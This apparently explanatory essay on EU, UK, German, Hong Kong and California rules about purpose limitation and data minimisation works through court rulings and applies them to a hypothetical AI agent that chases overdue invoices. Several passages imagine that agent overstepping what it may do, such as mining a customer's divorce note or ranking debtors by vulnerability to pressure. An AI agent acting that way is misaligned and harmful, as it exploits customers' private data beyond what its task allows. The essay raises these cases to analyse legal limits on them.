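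The Working Party called the use of telephone records to investigate crime a clear example of an incompatible purpose, because it had nothing to do with providing a telephone service. A national law implementing an EU directive required telecommunications companies to store details of every call for a year for use in investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. Only that legislation could make the use lawful, and the Court of Justice struck the directive down in 2014 because it interfered too much with fundamental rights.

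According to the Working Party, a controller cannot legitimise an incompatible use by changing the terms of a contract or pointing to a new business interest.

### Different tests in different countries

The Working Party drew up its list of factors partly in response to inconsistent national practice. Citing research for the European Commission, it reported that countries used different tests for compatibility and also differed on how broadly a controller could define a purpose, whether public bodies had separate rules, and when researchers could reuse data. The EU's own institutions could change a purpose only if their internal rules expressly permitted it.

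The Working Party acknowledged that the different tests might sometimes lead to the same result. It worried that they could also lead to different views of what a controller may do with data it already holds, which could weaken people's protection and burden businesses that operate in several countries. The evidence is mainly about the tests, so it doesn't show how often the same use was lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

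The GDPR gave every EU country the same list of factors for judging compatibility, and the Court of Justice applied them in its 2022 *Digi* judgment. But the list is not exhaustive and the factors have no set weights, so two authorities could consider the same factors and still disagree.

### The United Kingdom's list of compatible purposes

The United Kingdom has made some of these judgements in advance. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 8A and Annex 2 to the UK GDPR. Article 8A keeps the five factors but also lists cases in which a new purpose automatically counts as compatible, including consent, research that meets the statutory safeguards, and checking that the controller is complying with the data protection principles.

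Annex 2 adds further purposes, including:

- protecting public security or responding to an emergency;
- detecting, investigating or preventing crime;
- protecting someone's vital interests or safeguarding a vulnerable person;
- assessing or collecting tax;
- complying with a legal obligation.

Annex 2 also covers some disclosures to bodies that request data for a task in the public interest. The processing must still be necessary for the listed purpose. A controller that relied on consent to collect the data can use Annex 2 only if it can't reasonably be expected to obtain consent for the new purpose. Ministers can add to the list by regulation.

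This gives controllers more certainty, which is valuable in an emergency, but it also means nobody has to ask what the data subjects expected. The Working Party considered the local authority's plan to search housing grant claims for fire hazards a borderline case, partly because tenants might face penalties. Under the UK list, the search might count as compatible without anyone weighing those penalties, if the illegal conversions were crimes and the search was necessary to detect them.

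The list is less useful to ordinary businesses. It does not include chasing unpaid invoices, so a British firm that wanted to call the delivery number about one would still have to weigh the factors.

### Hong Kong's related purposes

Hong Kong's law applies a narrower test, under which a controller needs the data subject's express and voluntary consent to use data for a new purpose that is unrelated to the original one. The privacy commissioner applied this rule to three complaints described in the PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office Follows up on Three Cases* (2026), published in August alongside guidance on AI agents.

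In each case, a foreign domestic helper applied for loans and gave the lenders personal data about their employer without the employer's knowledge or consent. The data included names, home addresses and telephone numbers. One helper applied to as many as four lenders. All three helpers defaulted, and their employers eventually dismissed them. Lenders messaged and telephoned two of the employers about the debts, and one lender threatened to send a debt collector to an employer's home. The third employer found overdue notices in the mailbox.

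The commissioner found that all three helpers had broken the rule and sent them warning letters. She reminded helpers to get consent before using an employer's data for anything unrelated to their jobs, and told lenders to be vigilant.

These cases would probably be easy under Article 6(4) as well. An employer who gives a helper an address and telephone number for household work wouldn't expect a lender to use them to recover the helper's debts. The two approaches could give different results for the car recall. If warning owners about a fault is unrelated to registering their cars, Hong Kong's rule would require each owner's consent unless an exemption applied. The European test could allow the warning because it benefits the owners and the contract protects their data.

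Like an AI agent, the helpers had access to a household's or firm's information to do a job, but they used it for their own ends. The case is harder when an agent shares the same information while trying to complete its principal's task, because the sharing may well be related to that task.

### The EU's pending amendments

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital law. According to the law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, the proposed changes to the GDPR would confirm that further processing for scientific research is automatically compatible with the original purpose.

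The GDPR already treats research, archiving in the public interest and statistics favourably, but lawyers can disagree about whether the controller must still weigh the usual factors. The Working Party thought the controller had to do so under the old directive, whose wording was similar. A compromise text circulated within the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member countries' governments, would remove the need for a separate assessment under Article 6(4) for all three purposes. Another note from the Council of the EU confirmed that approach for scientific research.

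If research no longer needs a compatibility test, the definition of research will determine which new uses of data are exempt. The proposal would add such a definition to the GDPR for the first time (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). In its compromise note, the Council proposed criteria such as independence, a systematic method, ethical standards and results that others can verify. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe welcomed the progress but argued that the definition should depend on the nature and methods of the research, not on its expected contribution to innovation.

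The amendments were not yet law in early December 2026. The Council of the EU's draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, would have amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. It followed five earlier compromise texts. The governments did not adopt a position that month. Germany and seven other countries had asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the industry association AAVIT.

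The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the governments agreed their position on 21 October. The next day, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations could start once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The Parliament had many proposed amendments to consider, and the privacy group noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 of them to the GDPR and electronic privacy rules. On 27 November, Science Europe still described the negotiations as upcoming. The current Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4) continue to apply until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect.

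## What courts have ruled on changes of purpose

The Working Party's examples are not binding on courts. The leading rulings on changes of purpose come from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which apply different tests.

### The Digi test database

In April 2018 a technical failure affected a server at Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. Digi copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a new test database so it could run tests and correct the errors. It corrected them but didn't delete the copy.

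On 23 September 2019 Digi learned that an ethical hacker, someone who breaks into systems to expose their weaknesses, had accessed data about roughly 322,000 people. He proved it by sending the company a line from the test database. Digi fixed the weakness, signed a confidentiality agreement with him and offered him a reward. It also deleted the test database, and two days later reported the breach to Hungary's data protection authority.

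The authority found that Digi should have deleted the copy as soon as it finished the tests, but had kept a large amount of identifiable data for nearly 18 months for no purpose. It fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000, and told it to review all its databases. Digi challenged the decision in the Budapest High Court, which asked the CJEU whether copying the data had changed Digi's purpose for holding them.

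The CJEU held that every operation after collection is further processing, whatever its purpose, so copying customer records into a second database counts. But compatibility has to be assessed only if the later purpose differs from the original one. When Digi looks up a subscriber's address to send a bill, it is processing the data further, but the purpose hasn't changed, so no compatibility assessment is needed.

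Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts, and the parties disagreed about whether its test database served a different purpose. Digi argued that the purpose was the same, because the database kept subscribers' data accessible until Digi had corrected the errors. The authority argued that running tests and correcting errors was a different purpose. Both descriptions are plausible, because Digi was running tests to keep providing its service.

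The CJEU left the facts to the Budapest court. But it observed that, according to that court, Digi had created the database for tests and corrections, so the court should compare that purpose with the original one. If Digi could always describe its purpose as performing its contracts, it would rarely have to show that a new use was compatible, because almost anything a company does to stay in business helps it perform its contracts.

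An AI agent told to "get our overdue invoices paid" could describe its steps just as broadly, saying that it read the note about a customer's divorce to get an invoice paid. Under the CJEU's approach, the agent would first have to identify the immediate purpose of that step, to find out when the customer is under pressure, and then consider how that purpose relates to the task.

### The close-link test

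The CJEU then explained that the factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purpose of collection and the later processing, and ensure that the processing doesn't depart from people's legitimate expectations. Like the Working Party, the CJEU saw them as balancing predictability and flexibility.

The CJEU thought Digi's tests had a specific link to the subscription contracts, because errors in the subscriber database could harm the service customers had signed up for. Customers could also expect a company to correct such errors. Nothing in the Budapest court's account suggested that the data were sensitive, that the tests had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, but the CJEU told the Budapest court to check. The safeguards deserved close scrutiny because a hacker had got into the database.

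*GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, suggests that a controller may comply by satisfying just one of the Article 6(4) conditions. That is hard to reconcile with the judgment, which requires national courts to consider all the circumstances. A close link between the original and new purposes, for example, could hardly excuse a use that exposed sensitive data without safeguards.

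### Why Digi still had to delete the copy

Even if the copy was compatible with the original purpose, Digi could not keep it indefinitely. Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR allows a controller to keep data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. The CJEU held that this principle, called storage limitation, applies in addition to purpose limitation, and that processing which was lawful at first can become unlawful once the controller no longer needs the data. Digi said it had failed to delete the database through an oversight, but the CJEU considered this irrelevant.

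The Budapest court had also asked whether the time limit depended on how long Digi needed to correct the errors or to perform its contracts. The CJEU ruled that it depended on the time needed to correct the errors. Digi could therefore keep a customer's details in its main database for as long as the contract required, but it had to erase them from the test database once the tests and corrections were complete.

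AI agents are likely to make many copies like this. Suppose the agent chasing invoices exports the names and email addresses of late payers to a spreadsheet so that nobody gets two reminders. Once it has sent the reminders, it no longer needs the spreadsheet, although the firm still needs its customer records. To apply the *Digi* ruling, the agent would have to keep track of why it made each copy.

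### A tax register in a civil lawsuit

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Norra Stockholm Bygg AB v Per Nycander AB* (2023) that some new purposes don't need a close link to the original one. A Swedish building company known as Fastec had built an office building for Nycander and sued it for the unpaid balance. Nycander replied that Fastec's staff had worked fewer hours than the company claimed. To prove it, Nycander asked for the electronic register in which the workers had recorded their presence on the site over 16 months.

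Swedish tax law requires construction companies to keep such registers so that tax inspectors can detect undeclared work. Fastec objected that using the register in a lawsuit was incompatible with that purpose. Two lower courts still ordered Entral, the company that managed the register for Fastec, to produce it without redactions. The Swedish Supreme Court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR applied to such an order and whether judges had to consider the workers' interests.

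The CJEU answered yes to both questions. It agreed with Fastec that the lawsuit was a different purpose from tax inspection, and the workers hadn't consented to it. But a national law can replace the compatibility test to protect certain public interests. The CJEU held that these include the proper administration of justice and the enforcement of civil claims. Sweden's rules on documentary evidence could therefore justify the disclosure if they were necessary and proportionate.

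The judges still had to weigh the workers' interests, although Swedish courts had usually considered only how relevant a document was and whether the opposing party had an interest in withholding it. They also had to ask whether Nycander could prove its case by less intrusive means, such as hearing selected witnesses. If only some of the data were necessary, they had to consider further protection, for example replacing the workers' names with codes, limiting public access to the file, or forbidding the parties to use the data outside the case.

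In its *Decision Case no. Ö 1750-20* (2023), the Swedish Supreme Court ordered Entral to produce the register with the workers' personal identity numbers redacted. The court gave heavy weight to Nycander's need for evidence. It also reasoned that the names were not especially sensitive and that the companies' dispute hardly affected the workers. The law had also required that Nycander, as the developer, have access to the register during the construction work. The court excluded the identity numbers under the data minimisation principle because Nycander hadn't explained in detail why it needed them. It did not discuss whether witnesses could have proved the hours instead.

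If a law can authorise an incompatible use, the compatibility test has a smaller role than the wording of Article 5 suggests. *Quo Vadis Purpose Limitation?*, an academic article about the case, examines what function the test still has. The test still matters to a controller that has neither consent nor a suitable law to rely on. A business that thinks of a new use for its records is usually in that position.

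### From victim to accused

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *VS v Inspektor v Inspektorata kam Visshia sadeben savet* (2022), usually called *Inspektor*, arose from an incident in a Bulgarian bar. In 2013 prosecutors in the town of Petrich opened a case against an unknown person, in which a man identified as VS took part as a victim. Five years later the prosecutor accused everyone involved in the incident, including VS. VS complained that the prosecutors had used data they had collected about him as a victim to prosecute him.

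Directive 2016/680, which the EU adopted on the same day as the GDPR, governs criminal investigations and has its own version of purpose limitation. The Bulgarian court asked whether investigating and prosecuting crime were two aspects of one general objective.

The CJEU held that investigating a crime and prosecuting it are different purposes, even when the same authority does both in the same case. Investigators have to gather anything that might be relevant, because they don't yet know what happened. Prosecutors need evidence strong enough to prove a particular accusation. Much of what the investigators gathered may be unnecessary for that, and a prosecution can affect the person far more seriously. The purpose had therefore changed, and would have changed even if VS, the person being prosecuted, had been a suspect from the start.

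The change could still be lawful, because the directive allows an authority to use data for another criminal justice purpose if the law authorises it to do so and the processing is necessary and proportionate to the new purpose. The CJEU left the Bulgarian court to apply these conditions. It added that the court could consider prosecutors' need to rely on evidence from an investigation to identify those involved and prove what they did.

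VS's second complaint was about files that prosecutors had used to defend a lawsuit. He had sued the state, claiming that the length of the criminal case had damaged his health. In their defence, the prosecutors produced files from 2016, when they had looked into several complaints about him without opening a case. They wanted to show that those checks had caused his health problems. The CJEU held that the GDPR applied to this use, because defending a lawsuit is not a criminal justice purpose. National law could treat the defence as a task in the public interest, but the prosecutors could disclose only what they needed, and VS had to be able to comment on the evidence.

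Debt collection has a distinction similar to the one between investigating and prosecuting. Suppose the agent searches old correspondence to find out why a customer hasn't paid, and finds an email in which the customer asks for help with a faulty product. Quoting that email in a threat to sue, as proof that the goods arrived, is a different use with worse consequences for the customer. The agent would have to justify that use separately, even if the search was reasonable.

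### The German fresh-collection test

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which had struck down parts of the census law in 1983, developed a different test for data that the state obtains through surveillance. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* concerned the Federal Criminal Police Office, which could covertly bug homes, search computers remotely and intercept telephone calls to prevent international terrorism. Lawyers, journalists, a doctor, a psychologist and several current and former members of parliament challenged these powers and the rules on using the resulting data.

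The court accepted the powers in principle but found that many of the provisions lacked adequate limits. It distinguished between further use for the same purpose and a change of purpose. The purpose stays the same if the same authority uses the data for the same task and to protect the same legal interests, such as people's lives or the security of the state. The police can then treat what they have learned as a lead for another investigation, without showing again that there is a specific danger.

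If the purpose changes, the court applies a test it calls the "hypothetical recollection of data". The court asks whether the constitution would allow the state to collect the data again, by comparably intrusive means, for the new purpose. The data must also provide a specific basis for further investigation.

Police who intercept a suspected terrorist's calls to prevent a bombing might overhear two plans unrelated to the bombing, one to kidnap a child and the other to sell stolen bicycles. If the constitution would allow the police to intercept calls to prevent a kidnapping but not to catch a bicycle thief, they may act on the kidnapping plan but not the bicycle plan.

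The court applies a stricter rule to data from bugged homes and remote computer searches. The police may reuse these data, even for the same purpose, only if there is a danger that would have justified the original surveillance.

For other data, the test leaves some room for practical considerations. One authority may receive data from another even if it lacks the power to collect them itself, but the new purpose must always be of comparable weight. The same requirement applies to sharing data with foreign states.

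In earlier decisions the court had asked whether the new use was "incompatible" with the original purpose. It presented the fresh-collection test as a development of that approach and said the new test gave lawmakers slightly more leeway, because the danger no longer had to be as immediate. Justice Eichberger accepted much of the general framework but thought the majority demanded too much of lawmakers. One dissenting opinion suggested dropping the requirement of comparable weight. The majority replied that this would leave purpose limitation with almost no meaning in public security.

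The Federal Constitutional Court later used the same test in *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), which concerned data sharing between the police and the intelligence services. The court also found that data mining made the use of their joint database more intrusive.

### Automated police data analysis

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis system made by the American company Palantir. The police used it to search and connect records from several databases, along with telephone traffic data and the contents of seized phones. By late 2022, the system was accessible to 2,099 people, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. A Hamburg law permitted similar analysis, but the police there had not yet used the law.

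In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court restated the fresh-collection test and then considered whether purpose limitation was enough. The court pointed out that the principle dates from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking of data, which limited how much could be done. Software removes that practical limit and can combine records to reveal someone's movements, behaviour and relationships, even if each record alone reveals little. The court concluded that purpose limitation could then be inadequate on its own, and that the analysis itself needed a separate justification.

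How strong that justification must be depends on what data the police may use and how they may analyse them. Simple cross-checking of a few narrowly defined sources needs relatively little justification. If the analysis could produce detailed profiles or lead the police to investigate people who had nothing to do with a crime, they may normally use it only to protect especially important interests from an identifiable danger.

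The court found that the Hesse and Hamburg laws set too low a threshold for analysis intended to prevent future crimes. It declared the Hamburg provision void and let Hesse keep applying its own under strict conditions until September 2023 at the latest. It did not decide whether either law violated purpose limitation, because the complainants hadn't argued that point sufficiently. But it said the police would have to label data by origin, since otherwise they couldn't tell which restrictions applied.

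An agent with access to a firm's accounts, email and customer records could combine them in the same way. A bookkeeper might remember that one customer had mentioned a divorce, but an agent could search every email and note for signs of illness, family trouble or money problems, and rank all the debtors by how easily they would give in to pressure. Checking the records separately wouldn't reveal the problem if the firm had a legitimate reason to hold each of them, so the agent would also have to judge the combined result.

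### Rulings since 2024

In *Federal Criminal Police Office Act II* (2024), the Federal Constitutional Court reached a conclusion similar to the storage ruling in *Digi*. The police must in principle delete data once they have closed the case for which they collected them and achieved its purpose, but the court allowed exceptions.

On 18 June 2026 the CJEU ruled in *NTH Haustechnik v EM* (ICTRecht, *Privacy Case Law Blog*, 2026). A German labour court had asked whether it could use evidence containing personal data that a party might have collected unlawfully. The CJEU held that national legislation need not set out the conditions for using such evidence if established case law does so clearly and foreseeably. The case law must also serve a public interest and be proportionate to it. The GDPR allows controllers to refuse to erase data that they need for legal claims, but the court held that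 this exception does not by itself make it lawful to use the data.

In *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, the CJEU allowed an incompatible use on the basis of Sweden's written rules of procedure. After *NTH Haustechnik*, judges in countries with less detailed legislation can probably rely on case law as well. Neither of the CJEU's answers affects the close-link test.

### One set of facts, two answers

Suppose the firm with the overdue invoices maintains heating systems. At one customer's request, it installed sensors that record each room's temperature so that it can detect faults remotely. The records also show roughly when the family is at home. The customer refuses to pay a €300 invoice for January, saying that the heating hardly worked. The firm's agent plans to check the January records.

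Under the close-link test, the agent could probably look at the records. The invoice is for keeping the heating running, and the records show whether it ran. A customer who complains about the heating would expect the firm to look at them.

The fresh-collection test binds the German state and would apply to a private firm only by analogy. The agent would have to ask whether the firm could install sensors in someone's home, revealing when the family was there, to recover €300. It almost certainly could not, so the agent would not be allowed to use the records. That seems too strict, because the German court designed the test for people under covert surveillance, whereas this customer asked for the sensors and then complained about what they measure.

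The fresh-collection test can also be too lenient. Suppose the firm had promised to use a customer's mobile number only on the day of a delivery, but later called it about an unpaid invoice. The call would pass the test, because a creditor can lawfully ask a customer for a telephone number to discuss a debt. Under the close-link test, the promise would count heavily against the call, because it shaped what the customer expected.

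The fresh-collection test is probably most useful to an agent for intimate information that it already has permission to read. The agent can easily open the note about the divorce, and it may overestimate the note's relevance to the unpaid invoice. But few owners would phone a customer to ask about the divorce before deciding when to send a reminder.

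## How much a purpose justifies: data minimisation and necessity

Suppose the agent chasing invoices is checking whether a customer has a good reason for not paying. It could read the three emails that mention the invoice, or ten years of correspondence with that customer. Data minimisation can distinguish between these options, but the compatibility test can't, because both serve the same purpose.

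### Adequate, relevant and necessary

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Data are adequate if they are enough to achieve the purpose properly, so minimisation sometimes calls for more data. A firm with two customers called Anna Berg may send a reminder to the wrong one if it records only their names. Data are relevant if they have a real connection with the purpose. For a payment reminder, the delivery date may be relevant because it can show whether the invoice is due, but the customer's religion is not.

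Relevant data can still be unnecessary. Any of a customer's old emails might help explain a late payment, but once the agent has found a complaint about faulty goods, it probably doesn't need to read the rest.

The compatibility test compares two purposes, while the necessity test compares a purpose with the means of achieving it. A firm can fail either test and pass the other. For example, a firm that gives one customer's email address to a friend who sells insurance shares very little data, but for the wrong purpose.

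The word "necessary" also appears in Article 6(1), which lists six legal grounds for processing personal data. One is consent. The other five cover processing that is necessary for a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the data subject's interests don't override. Much of the case law on necessity concerns these five grounds, but the CJEU reads them together with data minimisation.

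### The railway's "Mr or Ms" field

SNCF Connect sells French train tickets, season tickets and discount cards online. Customers had to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame" to buy any of these. An association called Mousse complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, that the company didn't need this information to sell a ticket.

The CNIL closed the complaint in March 2021. It considered the title necessary to perform the transport contract, and found no breach of data minimisation because businesses and public bodies customarily address people by title. Mousse challenged the decision before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the CJEU whether custom could make the title necessary. It also asked whether it mattered that customers could later object to the use of their title.

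The CJEU answered no to both questions in *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL), SNCF Connect* (2025). Processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to a purpose that is integral to what the contract provides to the data subject. The controller must be able to show why it couldn't achieve the main object of the contract without that processing.

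The main object here was a train journey. The CJEU accepted that SNCF Connect had to communicate with passengers, for example to send tickets or announce changes, and that politeness might be part of this. But a polite greeting doesn't have to depend on the passenger's gender. The company could use a generic greeting for everyone, or only for customers who preferred not to give a title. *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the CJEU's press release, called this a "workable and less intrusive solution". SNCF Connect apparently used such greetings already. A customer who ticked the wrong title would still have got the same journey.

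At the hearing, the company added that it needed to know passengers' gender for night trains with carriages reserved for one gender, and for helping passengers with disabilities. The CJEU held that this couldn't justify asking everyone, because the company could ask only the people who wanted those services.

An agent can apply the same limit. If reminders to two customers bounce, it may need to look up those customers' postal addresses, but that doesn't justify collecting everyone's.

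The company also relied on its legitimate interest in marketing. To rely on this ground, a controller must tell people what the interest is when it collects their data, process only what is strictly necessary, and show that those people's rights don't outweigh the interest. The CJEU thought customers' names were enough to personalise marketing. It also doubted that someone buying a ticket would expect the company to process their gender identity, and told the French court to check for a risk of discrimination.

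SNCF Connect and the French government argued that each country's social customs should count. The CJEU replied that the provision on legitimate interests doesn't mention custom, and that generic greetings could respect it anyway. The right to object couldn't justify the processing either, because it applies only to processing that is already lawful. By the same reasoning, an agent couldn't justify copying a whole mailbox by promising to delete any email that someone complained about.

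In *Association Mousse* (31 July 2025), the Conseil d'État annulled the CNIL's decision. It found no evidence that a missing title would make it harder to check passengers' identity. It accepted that many customers probably expected the company to use their title, but said that an optional field would achieve the same result. It sent the complaint back to the CNIL to decide whether to order changes or impose a fine, and rejected Mousse's request that it do this itself. SNCF Connect had told the court that it would stop collecting titles completely by November 2025.

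### Where "objectively indispensable" came from

The CJEU had established this standard in July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. Meta collected data about Facebook users from its other services and from their visits to other companies' websites and apps, and linked it to their Facebook accounts. Under the ruling, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reproduces in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), Meta could call this processing necessary for its contract with users only if the "main subject matter of the contract" could not be achieved without it.

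The CJEU added that processing isn't necessary for a contract just because the contract mentions it or because it is useful. If a contract covers several services that the company could provide separately, necessity must be assessed for each one, so the company can't justify processing data for a service that doesn't need them by bundling it with one that does.

The judgment did not settle whether Facebook needed personalised advertising. Barczentewicz points out in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* that the CJEU explicitly discussed personalised content and left the question of necessity to the German court.

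Austria's courts ruled on the advertising question in a lawsuit that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. The lower courts held that Meta needed users' data to perform the contract, because users got a free, personalised platform in return for letting Meta use their data for advertising. The appeal court called this processing a fundamental pillar of the contract.

In *6 Ob 189/24y* (2025), the Austrian Supreme Court disagreed. Personalised advertising is a service that Meta provides to advertisers, whose payments fund the network. Users benefit because they don't have to pay, but the contract promises them a social network, which Meta can provide without personalising the advertisements. The court also rejected Meta's argument from legitimate interests and ordered it to stop processing Schrems's data for personalised advertising.

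### Advertising without limits of time or type

Schrems's lawsuit had already led to a CJEU ruling on data minimisation, *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024). Meta tracked users on other websites with cookies and embedded elements such as the "Like" button, which sent data to Meta when a page loaded, even if the user didn't click it. Meta could use the data it held to identify Schrems's interest in sensitive topics such as sexual orientation and target advertisements at him accordingly.

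The Austrian Supreme Court asked whether a platform could use all the personal data it held for targeted advertising, regardless of how old the data were or what type they were. The CJEU held that data minimisation forbids this. This applies whether the data come from the user or from someone else, and whether the platform collected them on its own site or elsewhere.

Schrems had also mentioned at a public panel discussion that he is gay. The CJEU left the Austrian court to decide whether he had made his sexual orientation public by saying so. Even if he had, the CJEU held, this did not permit Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation for advertising.

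According to noyb's *CJEU* (2024), a statement from the privacy group that Schrems founded, Meta's data could go back as far as 2004. The group argues that data minimisation applies even when users consent to personalised advertising. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta*, likewise describes minimisation as an independent limit that applies to lawfully collected data.

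The CJEU left national courts to decide which types of data a platform may use and for how long. The Austrian Supreme Court did not decide either question in Schrems's case. It had already found the advertising unlawful, so it did not need to rule on his complaint about minimisation.

In *Unzulässige Bereitstellung eines Tools zur Off-Site-Datenverarbeitung* (2025), the OLG München, a regional appeal court in Munich, held that processing unfiltered data from other websites breached the principle of data minimisation. But requiring a company to filter data doesn't settle how much it has to filter out.

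Limits of time and type would also help an agent trying to find out why a customer hasn't paid. It could search only emails sent since the customer placed the order, and leave out personal notes about the customer.

### Necessity as a procedure

The necessity test asks whether less intrusive means could reasonably work as effectively. The CJEU applied it in *Mousse* without prescribing an order, but a controller could follow five steps:

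1. Name the purpose of this particular use of data.
2. List the workable ways of achieving it, including ways that use no personal data.
3. Compare how effective they are.
4. Compare how far each one intrudes on the people affected.
5. Choose the least intrusive of those that are effective enough.

Suppose a customer owes €600, and the agent wants to know whether she has disputed the invoice before it sends a second reminder.

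| Option | Likely effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ask her in the reminder | Good if she replies | Very little |
| Search for emails that mention the invoice number | Finds most complaints | A few business emails |
| Read all her emails since the order | Finds nearly all complaints | May include personal matters |
| Read the firm's whole mailbox | Hardly any better | Exposes other customers and staff |

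The agent should probably search for the invoice number and also ask the customer in the reminder. If she replies that she complained weeks ago, but the search didn't find her email, the agent would have a reason to read the other emails she has sent since the order. So what is necessary can change during a task. But reading the whole mailbox would add almost nothing, so it would be hard to justify at any stage.

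### Where judgement enters

A controller can decide the outcome of the necessity test by describing its purpose narrowly. If SNCF Connect's purpose had been to address every customer as "Monsieur" or "Madame", collecting their titles would have been necessary. The CJEU avoided this by asking what communication with passengers was for.

Listing the alternatives also takes judgement, because a controller may overlook a less intrusive method or dismiss it as impractical. The French courts and authorities spent four years on whether the railway could demand a title before the Conseil d'État settled on an optional field. An agent may be able to list more options than a busy employee, but it can try only those its tools and permissions allow.

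Intrusion is hard to compare when the options affect people in different ways. Telephoning a customer about a debt might embarrass her in front of her family. Searching her old emails wouldn't, but she wouldn't know about it and so couldn't object. Researchers have proposed numerical measures of minimisation, but the courts in these cases made the comparison in words.

The hardest judgement is how much effectiveness to give up for a less intrusive method. The test is whether an alternative works as effectively, and the less intrusive option is often slightly worse. Suppose searching by invoice number would find nine complaints out of ten, and reading all the correspondence would also find the tenth. On a literal reading, the wider search is necessary because nothing less intrusive works as well. An agent trying to recover as much money as possible could use this reasoning to justify almost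 any intrusion that slightly improved its chances.

Courts have more discretion than that, because the test is what the controller could *reasonably* achieve, and the CJEU treats data minimisation as an expression of proportionality, which requires the intrusion to be proportionate to the aim. An optional field would give SNCF Connect fewer customers' titles than a compulsory one, yet the Conseil d'État considered the result the same. It seems to have measured success by whether the company could address customers as they expected, and those who left the field blank had presumably decided they didn't need a title.

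Neither court said how large a loss a controller must accept. A sensible guide is how serious the consequences would be if the less intrusive method failed. If the agent misses a complaint and sends a polite reminder, the customer can reply and the firm can apologise. If the agent misses the same complaint and the firm sues her, the result is much worse for both of them, so a wider search before suing would be easier to justify.

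### California's rule and the Honda decision

California has a similar rule. Section 1798.100(c) of its Civil Code requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected or processed the information, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. The state's regulations require businesses to consider the minimum information they need, the possible harm to consumers, and any safeguards against that harm.

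In March 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) fined American Honda Motor Co. $632,500, partly for demanding too much information. The CPPA's *Stipulated Final Order* (2025) applied more specific rules about privacy requests, but its reasoning is much the same.

Californians can tell a company to stop selling or sharing their personal information, and to limit its use of sensitive information. They can also ask to see, correct or delete what it holds. Honda used one web form for requests to opt out, limit use, see data or delete it. The form required at least eight fields, including name, full address, email address and telephone number, although Honda generally needed only two pieces of information to find someone in its database.

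The CPPA explained that a company has to check who is asking to get or delete someone's data, because an impostor could do real harm. An impostor who stops Honda from selling someone's data does little or no harm, so for those requests Honda could ask for what it needed to find the person's record, but not make them prove their identity. As with the railway's night trains, needing information for some requests didn't justify asking for it every time.

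Between July and September 2023, Honda required at least 119 people to give more information than necessary to opt out or limit the use of their data. It refused at least 20 requests because of its identity checks, and made at least 14 people confirm directly that they had authorised someone to act for them. These 153 cases accounted for $382,500 of the fine. *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda* (Burstein, Hutnik and colleagues, 2025) calculated that this was $2,500 per person, the maximum for an unintentional violation, and noted that the order didn't explain the other $250,000. The CPPA also objected to Honda's cookie settings and to its failure to produce contracts with advertising companies.

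No court reviewed the CPPA's reasoning, because Honda settled. The law firm ZwillGen's *In its First Settlement, CPPA Settles with Honda Over Alleged Privacy Violations* (2025) reports that Honda neither admitted nor denied most of the findings and did not admit breaking the law.

### Does "necessary" mean the same thing each time?

A critic could object that courts read "necessary" strictly when they dislike a use of data and loosely when they approve of it. A railway couldn't ask customers for their titles, but the Latvian tax authority might be entitled to details of every car advertised on a website. In the Swedish building dispute, the Supreme Court ordered disclosure of workers' names without discussing whether witnesses could have proved the hours instead.

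The courts give reasons for some of the difference. The CJEU reads the grounds in Article 6(1) narrowly because they allow a controller to process data without the person's consent. The standard also varies with the ground, as FRA's text of the *Meta* ruling shows. For a contract, the processing must be indispensable to what the company has promised the user, which excludes most of the company's own commercial aims. A legitimate interest can be almost any lawful aim, including marketing, but the controller must disclose it and weigh it against people's rights. Where a law requires the processing, that law must serve the public interest and be proportionate.

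This explains much of the contrast between the railway and the tax authority. SNCF Connect had to show that it needed the title to provide a train journey, or that its marketing interest justified collecting it. The Latvian authority was carrying out a public task, and finding undeclared sales may require data about many sellers.

The objection is stronger when people disagree about the same facts. The CNIL thought that SNCF Connect needed customers' titles, and the Conseil d'État found that it didn't. In Austria, two courts held that Meta needed personal data for advertising before the Supreme Court overruled them. All three courts considered the same contract, but the lower courts included how Meta makes money in their description of it, whereas the Supreme Court considered only what Meta provides to users.

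The same disagreement can arise over an agent's task. If the purpose is to give customers a fair chance to pay, the agent may need only a reminder and a few relevant emails. Far more data could count as necessary under the same test if the purpose is to maximise the firm's income.

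## What authorities have said about AI models and agents

The company that trained the model behind the firm's invoice agent probably used a lot of personal data, long before the firm had this debt to collect. Data protection authorities considered how purpose limitation applies to training before they considered agents, and some of their reasoning also applies to agents.

### Purposes over a model's life

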